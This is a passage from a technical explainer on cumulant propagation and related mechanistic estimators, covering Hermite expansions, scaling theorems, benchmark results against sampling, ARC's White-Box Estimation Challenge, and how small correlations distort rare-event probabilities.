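This is the function's Hermite expansion. Like a Taylor series, it approximates the function with polynomials. A Taylor series matches the function near one point, whereas a Hermite expansion cut off at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error when the input is Gaussian. It therefore works for ReLU, which has no Taylor series at zero because it has a corner there.

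The polynomials also interact simply. If $U$ and $V$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, the average product of the $j$th polynomial of $U$ and the $k$th polynomial of $V$ is zero unless $j = k$, in which case it is $k!\,\rho^k$. Multiplying two Hermite expansions together therefore leaves one term for each degree:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i), \phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, h_k(i)\, h_k(j)\, \mathrm{Cov}[Z_i, Z_j]^k.$$

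Here $h_k(i)$ is the $k$th Hermite coefficient of $\phi$ for unit $i$. It equals the $k$th derivative of the unit's mean output with respect to its mean input, so $h_1$ is the average slope in the pseudocode.

Maurice Kendall published the special case for a step function in 1941. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) proved the series for general activation functions in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. They wanted to know how input noise affects a network's output. Earlier methods either dropped the covariances, as Gast and Roth (2018) did, or approximated them separately for each activation function.

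An estimate needs more terms of the series when the correlation is close to 1 or $-1$. At width 256, two pre-activations in a network with random weights typically have a correlation of around 1/16. For ReLU units with mean 0, the second term is then 2% as large as the first, and the rest are negligible.

### A two-unit network that computes |x|

Suppose a network has a single standard Gaussian input $x$ and two hidden units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and its output is their sum. For any $x$, one unit outputs $|x|$ and the other outputs 0, so the network computes $|x|$.

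The estimated mean is $0.399 + 0.399 = 0.798$, which is exact. Means are always exact with one hidden layer, because the pre-activations really are Gaussian. For the variance, each unit contributes 0.341, and the total is

$$0.341 + 0.341 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)].$$

If we assume the units are independent, we get a variance of 0.682. But they are never on at the same time, so their outputs have negative covariance. The pre-activations $x$ and $-x$ have covariance $-1$, and both average slopes are $1/2$, so the first term of the series is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = -0.25$. Adding it twice reduces the total to 0.182. The product of the two outputs is always 0, so the exact covariance is $0 - 0.399^2 = -0.159$, and the true variance is 0.363.

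| Covariance used | Its value | Variance of $\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | 0 | 0.682 |
| First term of the series | −0.250 | 0.182 |
| Terms up to $k = 2$ | −0.170 | 0.341 |
| Terms up to $k = 4$ | −0.164 | 0.354 |
| Exact | −0.159 | 0.363 |

Assuming independence gives nearly twice the true variance, while covariance propagation, which uses only the first term, gives half of it. Accounting for the correlation in this way therefore turns an overestimate into an underestimate without reducing the proportional error. If $|x|$ were the output and a catastrophe meant an unusually large value, this error in the variance would matter far more for estimating the probability of a catastrophe than for estimating an average.

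Adding more terms of the series would fix this example. So would a more recent method by Kuang and Lin, which calculates every covariance exactly when the pre-activations are Gaussian. Wu and colleagues calculate that this extra work makes little difference in wide random networks, where two different units are hardly ever as strongly correlated as $x$ and $-x$. But a trained network may well contain such strongly correlated pairs.

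### Relationships among three or more activations

Means and covariances can fail to capture a relationship between variables. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $C = AB$. Any two of the three variables are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But the product $ABC$ is always 1, and a calculation from means and covariances alone would give it an average of 0.

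Cumulants measure what is left over in this way. Their definition is a rule for splitting an average product into contributions from smaller groups, called the partition formula. For three variables it reads

$$E[XYZ] = \kappa(X,Y,Z) + \kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z),$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. A cumulant $\kappa$ of one variable is its mean, and a cumulant of two is their covariance. Everything else in the formula is then known, so it defines the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$, and the same rule for four variables defines the fourth-order one. For the coin flips, $\kappa(A,B,C) = 1$.

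A variable can also appear more than once in a cumulant. $\kappa(X,X)$ is the variance of $X$, and $\kappa(X,X,X)$ measures how lopsided its distribution is. If some of the variables in a cumulant are independent of all the others, the cumulant is zero. Christiano and colleagues use this to extend the presumption of independence. They guess that the $k$th-order cumulant of $k$ variables is zero unless there is a reason to expect the variables to interact as a group. Presuming that variables are jointly Gaussian is the same as making this guess for every order above the second.

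Cumulants suit neural networks because summing tends to shrink them. The output of a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input is far from Gaussian, with a skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) of 1.64. But if the next layer adds 256 such outputs, independent and equally weighted, the sum has a skewness of only 0.10. If the weights have random signs, the skewness is smaller still because the skews partly cancel.

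In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) followed cumulants through particular networks before and after training, using Feynman diagrams to organise the calculation. On handwritten digits, means and covariances accounted for most of the processing in the inner layers, while the first layer also drew on higher-order patterns in the images. This is encouraging for methods that neglect high orders, but they judged the networks by mean squared error, which depends only on the means and variances of the output. A tail probability also depends on higher cumulants.

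### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues' general algorithm chooses a maximum order $K$ and tracks all cumulants up to that order. Mean propagation is the case $K = 1$ and covariance propagation is $K = 2$. The weight matrix is again the easy part, because a cumulant of sums expands into a sum of cumulants:

$$\kappa(Z_a, Z_b, Z_c) = \sum_{i,j,k} W_{ai}\,W_{bj}\,W_{ck}\;\kappa(X_i, X_j, X_k).$$

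This is exact but requires a lot of computation. A layer of width 256 has 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones, and the work per layer grows as $n^{K+1}$.

For the activation function, the algorithm uses a generalisation of the covariance series, which Wu and colleagues describe with diagrams. To find the joint cumulant of several outputs, draw a circle for each output and put any number of dots in each circle. A circle with $k$ dots contributes that unit's $k$th Hermite coefficient, divided by $k!$. Then divide all the dots into groups. Each group contributes the cumulant of the pre-activations whose dots it contains. Multiply these contributions together, and add up the results for every possible number of dots and every grouping that obeys two rules:

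- The groups must link all the circles together. Otherwise the diagram describes separate relationships, not a joint one.
- No group may consist of a single dot, or of two dots from the same circle. The Hermite coefficients already account for each unit's mean and variance.

The covariance series is the case of two circles whose dots pair off across the gap, which is the only possibility when the pre-activations are Gaussian. For three different units, the largest terms are

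$$h_1(a)h_1(b)h_1(c)\,\kappa(Z_a,Z_b,Z_c) \;+\; h_1(a)h_2(b)h_1(c)\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_a,Z_b]\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_b,Z_c]$$

and two more like the last, with $a$ or $c$ in the middle. The products of covariances remain even if $Z$ is exactly Gaussian and $\kappa(Z_a,Z_b,Z_c)$ is zero. So an activation function can create a three-way relationship out of pairwise ones, and an algorithm that resets the higher cumulants to zero at every layer loses it.

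The full sum is infinite for ReLU, so the algorithm keeps only the diagrams that are large enough to matter at the chosen $K$. This truncation would fail with a Taylor series, even for a smooth activation function, because each diagram would belong to an infinite family of equally large ones that differ only in how many means and variances they include. A Hermite coefficient adds up the whole family in advance.

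### Repeated units and the two repairs

Truncating the series is still inaccurate when the same unit appears twice in a cumulant. For two different units, the neglected terms shrink as the network widens because the units become less correlated. But the variance of an activation is its covariance with itself, and a unit's correlation with itself is always 1. For a ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, the first term of the covariance series gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, a 27% error at any width.

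The covariance propagation pseudocode avoids the problem by calculating variances separately, from the average of $\phi(Y)^2$. Wu and colleagues extend this to all orders with what they call power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the activations, such as $\phi(Z_i)^2$, in which every unit is different. For example,

$$\kappa(X_i, X_i, X_j) = \kappa(X_i^2, X_j) - 2\,\kappa(X_i)\,\kappa(X_i, X_j).$$

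Unit $i$ appears twice on the left side but only once in each cumulant on the right, either as $X_i$ or as $X_i^2$. The algorithm treats "apply $\phi$, then square" as a new activation function with its own Hermite coefficients, computes the right side with the diagram formula, and converts the result back to ordinary cumulants. One-dimensional integrals then account for the strong dependence of a unit on itself, and the truncated series is needed only for the weak correlations between different units.

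Repeated units require another repair when $K$ is odd. For networks with random weights and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove how fast the cumulants of the pre-activations shrink with width. Leaving out constant factors, the typical sizes are:

| Cumulant | Scales with width as | At $n = 256$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa(Z_i)$, the mean | 1 | 1 |
| $\kappa(Z_i, Z_i)$, the variance | 1 | 1 |
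| $\kappa(Z_i, Z_j)$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 1/16 |
| Any third-order cumulant | $n^{-1}$ | 1/256 |
| $\kappa(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j)$ | $n^{-1}$ | 1/256 |
| Fourth-order, not all units in pairs | $n^{-3/2}$ | 1/4096 |

A fourth-order cumulant whose units come in pairs is as large as a third-order one, so an algorithm with $K = 3$ that ignored all fourth-order cumulants would drop terms as large as those it keeps. Similarly, variances are as large as means, so mean propagation can't ignore them.

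Tracking every fourth-order cumulant would defeat the purpose of stopping at $K = 3$, so the algorithm stores only the sum of $\kappa(X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$, called the full trace. For $K = 1$, the full trace is the sum of the variances, and dividing it by $n$ gives the $v$ of mean propagation. At the next layer, the algorithm spreads the total evenly, as if no direction among the activations were special. The details this discards mostly average out when the weights are random, because a random weight matrix has no preferred direction. Training gives the weights preferred directions, so the shortcut may lose something important in a trained network. An "augmented" version of the algorithm keeps more of these higher-order details but requires more computation.

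Neither repair is optional. When Wu and colleagues removed both, the error stopped shrinking as networks became wider.

### Factorizing the largest table

Most of the work for $K \geq 3$ goes into multiplying the table of highest-order cumulants by the weights. For $K = 3$ that table has $n^3$ entries, and multiplying it out takes on the order of $n^4$ operations. The factorized version of the algorithm never writes the table down. It stores three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with $n$ rows, from which anyone could reconstruct an entry:

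$$\kappa(X_i, X_j, X_k) = \sum_r A_{ir}\,B_{jr}\,C_{kr},$$

averaged over the six orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. To take the table through a weight matrix, the algorithm replaces $A$, $B$ and $C$ by $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$. If the matrices have a number of columns proportional to $n$, this takes on the order of $n^3$ operations.

The Gaussian input has no third-order cumulants, so activation functions create all of them, largely from products of two covariances like those in the three-unit formula. The compact form is possible because these products are built from $n \times n$ matrices, which the algorithm can store directly. Each hidden layer adds $6n$ columns, which the algorithm keeps and multiplies by every later weight matrix. The total computation therefore grows as $n^3L^2$ for $L$ hidden layers, compared with $n^4L$ for the basic version, which gives the same answer.

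With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, factorizing reduces the number of operations by about a factor of five, judging by the largest terms in the published operation counts. The reduction grows with width and shrinks with depth, and in a narrow, deep network factorizing increases the number of operations. The same method works for higher $K$, where it also removes one factor of $n$. In the theorems about wide random networks, removing that factor lets the algorithm beat Monte Carlo sampling rather than only match it.

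### The 2022 version and its impossible answers

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which take numbers as input and combine them with gates that add or multiply. The simplest form of the algorithm tracks only means and assumes that the inputs to each multiplication are independent. This fails when a quantity is multiplied by itself. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the algorithm estimates the mean of $z \times z$ as 0, but the true mean is 1. Tracking covariances corrects this, because adding the covariance to the product of the means gives the exact mean of a product. For the circuit $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$ with independent standard Gaussian inputs, tracking only means gives an estimate of 0, while also tracking covariances gives the correct mean of 1.

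The 2022 version could also take an argument $\pi$ as input. A large circuit has too many cumulants to track, so $\pi$ lists the ones worth tracking, and the algorithm sets the rest to zero. To combine several arguments, it merges their lists. This is a working, if limited, example of a heuristic estimator that improves its estimate when someone points out a relevant correlation. The computation grows as the square of the circuit's size if all pairs are tracked, but only in proportion to the size of the circuit and the list if the list is short.

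But setting unlisted cumulants to zero can contradict the listed ones. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes $\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y] = \mathrm{Cov}[Y,Z] = 0.9$ but omits $\mathrm{Cov}[X,Z]$. The algorithm then estimates

$$E[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

although a square is never negative. Two variables that both track $Y$ so closely must also track each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. A better default is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which assumes that $X$ and $Z$ are related only through $Y$ and gives an estimate of 0.42.

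Tracking every covariance solves this problem at second order, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no solution at higher orders that avoids an exponential slowdown. For example, suppose a variable has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and its sixth cumulant is set to zero because nobody has calculated it. The partition formula then gives $E[X^6] = 1{,}515$. But $E[X^4]$ is 103, and a variable with variance 1 and that fourth moment must have a sixth moment of at least $103^2 = 10{,}609$. The default guess of zero is therefore impossible, because it would make the average of $(100X - X^3)^2$ negative.

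Probability estimates can be negative too. A variable that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so a negative estimate for a square can become a negative estimate for a probability, and the estimate for the opposite event then exceeds 1. Rounding negative estimates up to zero makes them possible but not consistent. If three mutually exclusive events that cover every case have estimates of $-0.2$, $0.6$ and $0.6$, rounding raises their total from 1 to 1.2. It also discards whatever evidence lowered the first estimate.

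The 2026 algorithm avoids part of this problem. Covariance propagation can't produce a negative variance, because it tracks every pair and because the terms it drops from the covariance series would only have added to each unit's own variance, which it calculates exactly. Above second order there is no such protection. To estimate a tail probability, the algorithm treats the catastrophe detector as one last activation function, for instance a step that outputs 1 when a score exceeds a threshold $t$. If the score has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant $\kappa_3$, and its higher cumulants are zero, the diagram formula gives

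$$\Pr(\text{score} > t) \approx \big(1 - \Phi(t)\big) + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2 - 1)\,g(t).$$

At $t = 3$ the Gaussian part is 0.00135. A third cumulant of 0.1 raises the estimate by 44%, which is sensible for a slightly skewed score, but a third cumulant of $-0.3$ makes the estimate negative. The correction also grows relative to the Gaussian part as the threshold rises. At $t = 6$, where the Gaussian probability is one in a billion, a third cumulant of $-0.03$ is enough to make the estimate negative.

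## Accuracy on wide networks with random weights

Cumulant propagation gives good estimates only if the cumulants it leaves out are small. In a wide network with random weights they usually are. Consider one pre-activation, $Z = \sum_i w_i X_i$, in a network of width $n$ whose weights are independent, with mean 0 and a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the activations $X_i$ were independent too, the $r$th cumulant of $Z$ would be

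$$\kappa_r(Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^r\,\kappa_r(X_i),$$

a sum of $n$ terms of size about $n^{-r/2}$. For even $r$, every $w_i^r$ is positive, so the sum can be as large as $n \cdot n^{-r/2}$. For odd $r$ the signs are random and most of the sum cancels, which leaves about $\sqrt{n} \cdot n^{-r/2}$. The variance therefore stays the same size at any width, while the third and fourth cumulants shrink like $1/n$ and the fifth and sixth like $1/n^2$.

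A joint cumulant of $r$ different units is smaller, with a typical size of $n^{-(r-1)/2}$, because each of its terms contains a product of different weights, whose sign is random whether $r$ is even or odd. The activations of a real network are not independent, but these sizes match the ones that Wu and colleagues proved for random networks with polynomial activation functions. An algorithm that tracks orders up to $K$, and makes the repair for repeated units when $K$ is odd, leaves out cumulants of size about $n^{-K/2}$, so its squared error should be about $n^{-K}$.

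### Two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers $L$, fixed polynomial activation functions and standard Gaussian inputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard initialization for ReLU networks. An estimator receives the weights and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its squared error on each output, averaged over random weights, must be $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ as $n$ tends to infinity. Monte Carlo sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to achieve this, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations, so its running time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

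- **Matching sampling.** The basic version of cumulant propagation achieves squared error $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, for any tolerance that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.
- **Beating sampling.** If $\varepsilon^2 = O(1/n^2)$ as well, the factorized version achieves the same error in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ faster than sampling.

The running times follow from the choice of $K$. The algorithm uses the smallest $K$ for which $n^{-K} \leq \varepsilon^2$, and the basic version takes time proportional to $n^{K+1}$. Because no smaller $K$ would work, $n^{K-1} < 1/\varepsilon^2$, and multiplying both sides by $n^2$ gives $n^{K+1} < n^2/\varepsilon^2$. When $K \geq 3$, factorizing removes one factor of $n$, which reduces the bound to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Factorizing can't speed up covariance propagation ($K = 2$), which takes time $n^3$.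 This is at most $n/\varepsilon^2$ only when $\varepsilon^2 \leq 1/n^2$, so the $n/\varepsilon^2$ bound needs the extra condition.

These guarantees have several limits. The proofs don't cover ReLU networks, the most common kind, because ReLU is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect that more work would extend them. The constants can grow with depth. The guarantees hold on average over random weights, so results can still be bad on a few networks. They also hold in the limit of infinite width, so they don't establish any definite accuracy at width 256. Finally, the theorems bound the absolute error, which is a weak guarantee for a tail probability. If the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, an estimator that always returns zero is well within tolerance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the algorithm is useful for rare events.

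### Measurements at practical widths

Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and $K$ from 1 to 4, using five random seeds for each setting. They estimated the true means by Monte Carlo sampling with $2^{34}$ inputs, about 17 billion. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run's output. In these units, sampling with $N$ runs has an error of exactly $1/N$, which makes the methods easy to compare at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

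At width 256, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of 1 to 10. Results were similar for tanh and for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

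The squared error also fell with width as predicted. For large $n$ it was proportional to $n^{-K}$, so with $K = 3$, doubling the width divides it by eight. The two repairs for repeated units stop the error from levelling off as width increases. Without them, the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

The method works badly in narrow networks, especially deep ones. Tracking more cumulants can increase the error in these networks, because the higher-order terms are no longer small and the series the algorithm sums doesn't converge. In some settings, the squared error was more than ten times that of a single random run.

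Depth causes trouble at any width. Each layer introduces new errors and passes on the old ones, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the normalised squared error is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. They haven't proved this, but at width 256 the measured error rose roughly as $L^K$ once $L$ was large. The error of Monte Carlo sampling, in the same units, doesn't depend on depth at all.

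With $K = 4$, going from four hidden layers to eight multiplies the conjectured error by 16. The factorized algorithm also takes nearly four times as many operations, while a run of the network takes about twice as many. Together, these changes make the algorithm roughly 30 times worse relative to sampling, enough to cancel most of a 10- to 100-fold advantage. A wider network would restore the advantage, but nobody has shown how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. Wu and colleagues believe an algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth is possible.

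These comparisons count operations rather than running time. Measured by running time on B200 graphics processors, the algorithms still outperform sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but their relative performance is generally worse, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that sampling often does better. Most of the time goes to a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in slow Python code. The code also does redundant work that the published counts leave out. A table of fourth-order cumulants contains each value many times, because $\kappa(X_1,X_2,X_3,X_4)$ doesn't depend on the order of the four units. The published counts assume an efficient program that uses this symmetry to multiply the table by the weights with about 5/32 of the operations. Better engineering could probably close much of the gap between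 the savings in operations and the savings in time.

### A test on rare events

To test the method on tail probabilities, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and, in place of a fourth ReLU, a step function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean of each output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3. That probability varies greatly with the weights, so they grouped the results from 205 random networks into seven ranges, each covering a factor of ten. Within each range, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability to get a relative error.

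Cumulant propagation, using the factorized algorithm with $K = 3$, took about as many operations as $N = 5{,}695$ runs of the network. With that many runs, Monte Carlo sampling starts to fail at probabilities around $1/N$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It was more accurate than every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$, around $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

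Two of the baselines use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to sampled activations and reads the rare event's probability off its tail. For probabilities below $1/N$, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling the mean, variance and third cumulant of the input to the step function, then applying the same threshold formula as cumulant propagation.
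3. Sampling only the mean and variance, then assuming a Gaussian.
4. Guessing zero.
5. Monte Carlo sampling.

Guessing zero always has a relative error of 100%. Monte Carlo sampling can do worse, because its relative error is $1/\sqrt{pN}$, which reaches 1,000% when $p$ is a hundredth of $1/N$. At that $p$, nearly all runs of $N$ samples return zero, but about one in a hundred finds a single event and gives an estimate 100 times the true value.

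Most of the Gaussian method's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, since replacing its sampled mean and variance with propagated ones made little difference. Adding the third cumulant helped even when it was estimated by sampling, but that estimate is noisy. For a roughly Gaussian variable with variance 1, 5,695 samples give a third cumulant with a standard error of about $\sqrt{6/5695} \approx 0.03$. At a probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the threshold is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, where an error of 0.03 changes the estimate by about half of the true probability. Cumulant propagation has no sampling noise and computed the third cumulant more accurately.

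The same sensitivity probably explains why the method fails further into the tail. The contribution of an $r$th-order cumulant, relative to the Gaussian part of the estimate, grows roughly as the $r$th power of the threshold. Cumulants that hardly affect the mean can therefore dominate the estimate when the probability is small enough.

Relative error also penalizes underestimates less than overestimates. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 900%, while one ten times too low has an error of 90%, and one a million times too low has an error just under 100%. An error near 100% could therefore come from an estimate that makes the event look far too unlikely. And the test didn't include importance sampling, which can be very efficient when the event is just one score being unusually high.

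### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

Cumulant propagation repeatedly works out the effect of one more step of a calculation, then simplifies the result before it becomes too large. Wu calls such algorithms deduction–projection estimators. The Alignment Research Center has applied this idea to several problems that have randomly chosen parameters, as the random MLPs do, but don't involve deep networks.

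Its first success was with half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Given $k$ random directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ in $n$ dimensions, the problem is to find the probability that a random $x$ lies in all $k$ half-spaces $v_t \cdot x \geq 0$. This is also the probability that all $k$ units in a ReLU layer are on. Assuming the $k$ conditions are independent gives $2^{-k}$, about one in a billion for $k = 30$.

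The algorithm in the Alignment Research Center's account starts with the constant function 1 and processes the directions $v_t$ one at a time. For each direction, it multiplies its current function by a step function that is 1 when $v_t \cdot x \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most $d$. Finally, it calculates the exact mean of the last polynomial. The limit $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d \leq 1/\varepsilon^2$, so a tighter tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows a higher degree.

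Two directions are enough to see how this works. For a standard Gaussian $x$, the best linear approximation to the first step function is

$$\frac12 + \frac{v_1 \cdot x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Multiplying it by the second step function and taking the mean gives

$$\frac14 + \frac{\rho}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{where } \rho = v_1 \cdot v_2.$$

The true probability is $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. Using a constant instead of the linear approximation would have given $1/4$, the answer under independence, so the linear term accounts for the correlation. In 256 dimensions, $\rho$ is typically around $1/16$, and the linear approximation is then off by less than 0.00001.

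Low-degree polynomials are a good choice because the simplified function only has to give the right average after multiplication by the remaining factors, whose distribution the algorithm knows in advance. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes how to find the components that matter most on average over the remaining factors and discard the rest. With random half-spaces, no direction is special, so the degree-$d$ part of the remaining factors spreads over roughly $n^d$ different polynomials. When $d$ is large, each of these polynomials matters little, so dropping the high degrees loses little accuracy.

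The problem is similar for a random 3-CNF formula, which is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$", all of which must hold. The goal is to estimate the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability $7/8$, so assuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^m$ for $m$ clauses. But clauses that share variables are not independent. The algorithm adds one clause at a time and again keeps the most useful part of the information about this dependence. For both half-spaces and 3-CNF formulas, the method matches or beats random sampling up to logarithmic factors.

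Beating sampling can mean very little, because on some problems a guess of zero does it. Estimating the permanent of a matrix is one example. The permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix is the sum of $n!$ products, each of $n$ entries with one from each row and one from each column. Dividing the permanent by $n!$ gives the average product, which one can estimate by sampling. If every entry is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the products are uncorrelated and their average is nearly always tiny. A guess of zero then has a mean squared error of only $1/n!$, while sampling $N$ products has an error of about $1/N$. For $n = 20$, sampling would need around $2 \times 10^{18}$ products to match the guess. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1 instead, zero is a poor guess because the products are never negative and many of them are positively correlated. On that problem, the Alignment Research Center's work is still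 further behind sampling.

The half-space method also relies on the directions having no preferred orientation. The Alignment Research Center believes it can handle one special kind of preferred orientation, but it has no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) asked in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* whether estimates of this kind can always do strictly better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the structure of a computation instead of from sampled behaviour. To compare estimators, they added up the squared errors at increasing computing budgets. For sampling, the total is proportional to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which grows without limit, so an estimator with a finite total must beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor.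 They found such estimators for random CNF formulas and for contractions of random tensors (large sums of products over multidimensional tables of random numbers).

They conjectured that one always exists. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in Lean, a computer proof checker. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an algorithm looks up, and makes the version about computing time very likely false. The Alignment Research Center still expects that matching sampling in every case is possible, and the counterexample doesn't rule this out. But it removes a hoped-for shortcut. If good mechanistic estimators always beat sampling, people or AI systems could have searched for them using a purely formal test, without first defining "mechanistic".

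### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd organised a public contest to address the poor scaling with depth. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to improve on ARC's algorithms for random ReLU networks. "White-box" methods use a network's weights, while "black-box" methods use only its outputs. The rules allowed both, but ARC strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling.

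An entry is a program that reads the weights of a network and estimates the mean activation of every unit. As AIcrowd explains, only the last layer counts towards the ranking. The grader compares the estimates with means from a very large number of samples, and multiplies the squared error by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by 0.5 if the entry used less than half. The budget limits arithmetic operations, not time, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The final ranking uses networks that nobody has seen, to discourage entrants from tuning their programs to particular ones.

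The organisers changed the networks twice, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets out for the two main phases:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

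In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the entrant skye_nygaard (2026), describes running every network on the same fixed set of inputs, whose positions on a sphere make the averages exact for any polynomial of degree up to 5. On the 50 public networks, this gave a squared error of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the Monte Carlo reference. Like random sampling, the method assumes that a network behaves on other inputs as it does on the ones it was run on.

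The conjectured depth scaling suggests why sampling did so well. The Phase 1 budget allows about 65,000 runs of a network, so sampling has a normalised squared error of about 1/65,000. With 32 layers and width 256, $(L/n)^K$ is 1/64 for covariance propagation and 1/512 for $K = 3$. The constants $c_K$ are unknown, but they would have to be very small for either method to match sampling.

The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. The compute budget again allows about 65,000 runs, but $(L/n)^K$ falls to about 1/4,000 for covariance propagation and 1/260,000 for $K = 3$. Based on Wu and colleagues' published operation counts, covariance propagation would use only about 5% of the budget, while the factorized algorithm with $K = 3$ would need roughly four times the budget. To beat sampling this way, an entrant would probably have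 to reduce the computation needed for third-order propagation or make covariance propagation more accurate.

Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026. It has $100,000 in prizes, in addition to the $50,000 for Phase 1. One prize is for the submission that most advances the Alignment Research Center's research, and the judges consider both its score and the ideas in its write-up. AIcrowd says the organisers will publish a report with the final rankings and a classification of entrants' methods.

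## How a small missed correlation distorts a rare probability

The White-Box Estimation Challenge scores entrants on averages, where overlooking a weak correlation does little harm. Overlooking the same correlation can put a tail probability wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude. An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how much can depend on independence. A catastrophe detector converts a model's suggested action into a list of numbers, and flags the action only if it is "too large" in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, an analyst finds a feature, meaning a pattern of activations inside the model, that pushes the action that way. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

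$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

This probability is too small to measure by sampling. The estimate is correct if the features are independent, but it does not show how the probability changes if they are slightly dependent.

### Twenty features with a common cause

Suppose some rare condition, which holds on one input in a million, switches on all 20 features. On every other input the features are independent, and each is active 0.9999% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 1%. The probability that all 20 are active is now

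$$10^{-6} + (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 0.009999^{20} \approx 10^{-6},$$

which is $10^{34}$ times the estimate.

Almost nothing else about the features has changed. The covariance of any two is about $10^{-6} \times 0.99^2 = 9.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Dividing it by the variance of one feature, $0.01 \times 0.99$, gives a correlation of about 0.0001, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two always agree. The average number of active features is 0.2 with or without the common cause, and the variance of that number rises by only 0.2%. The damage appears when many features have to be active together:

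| Number of features | All active, if independent | All active, with the common cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{-4}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.01 |
| 3 | $10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 |
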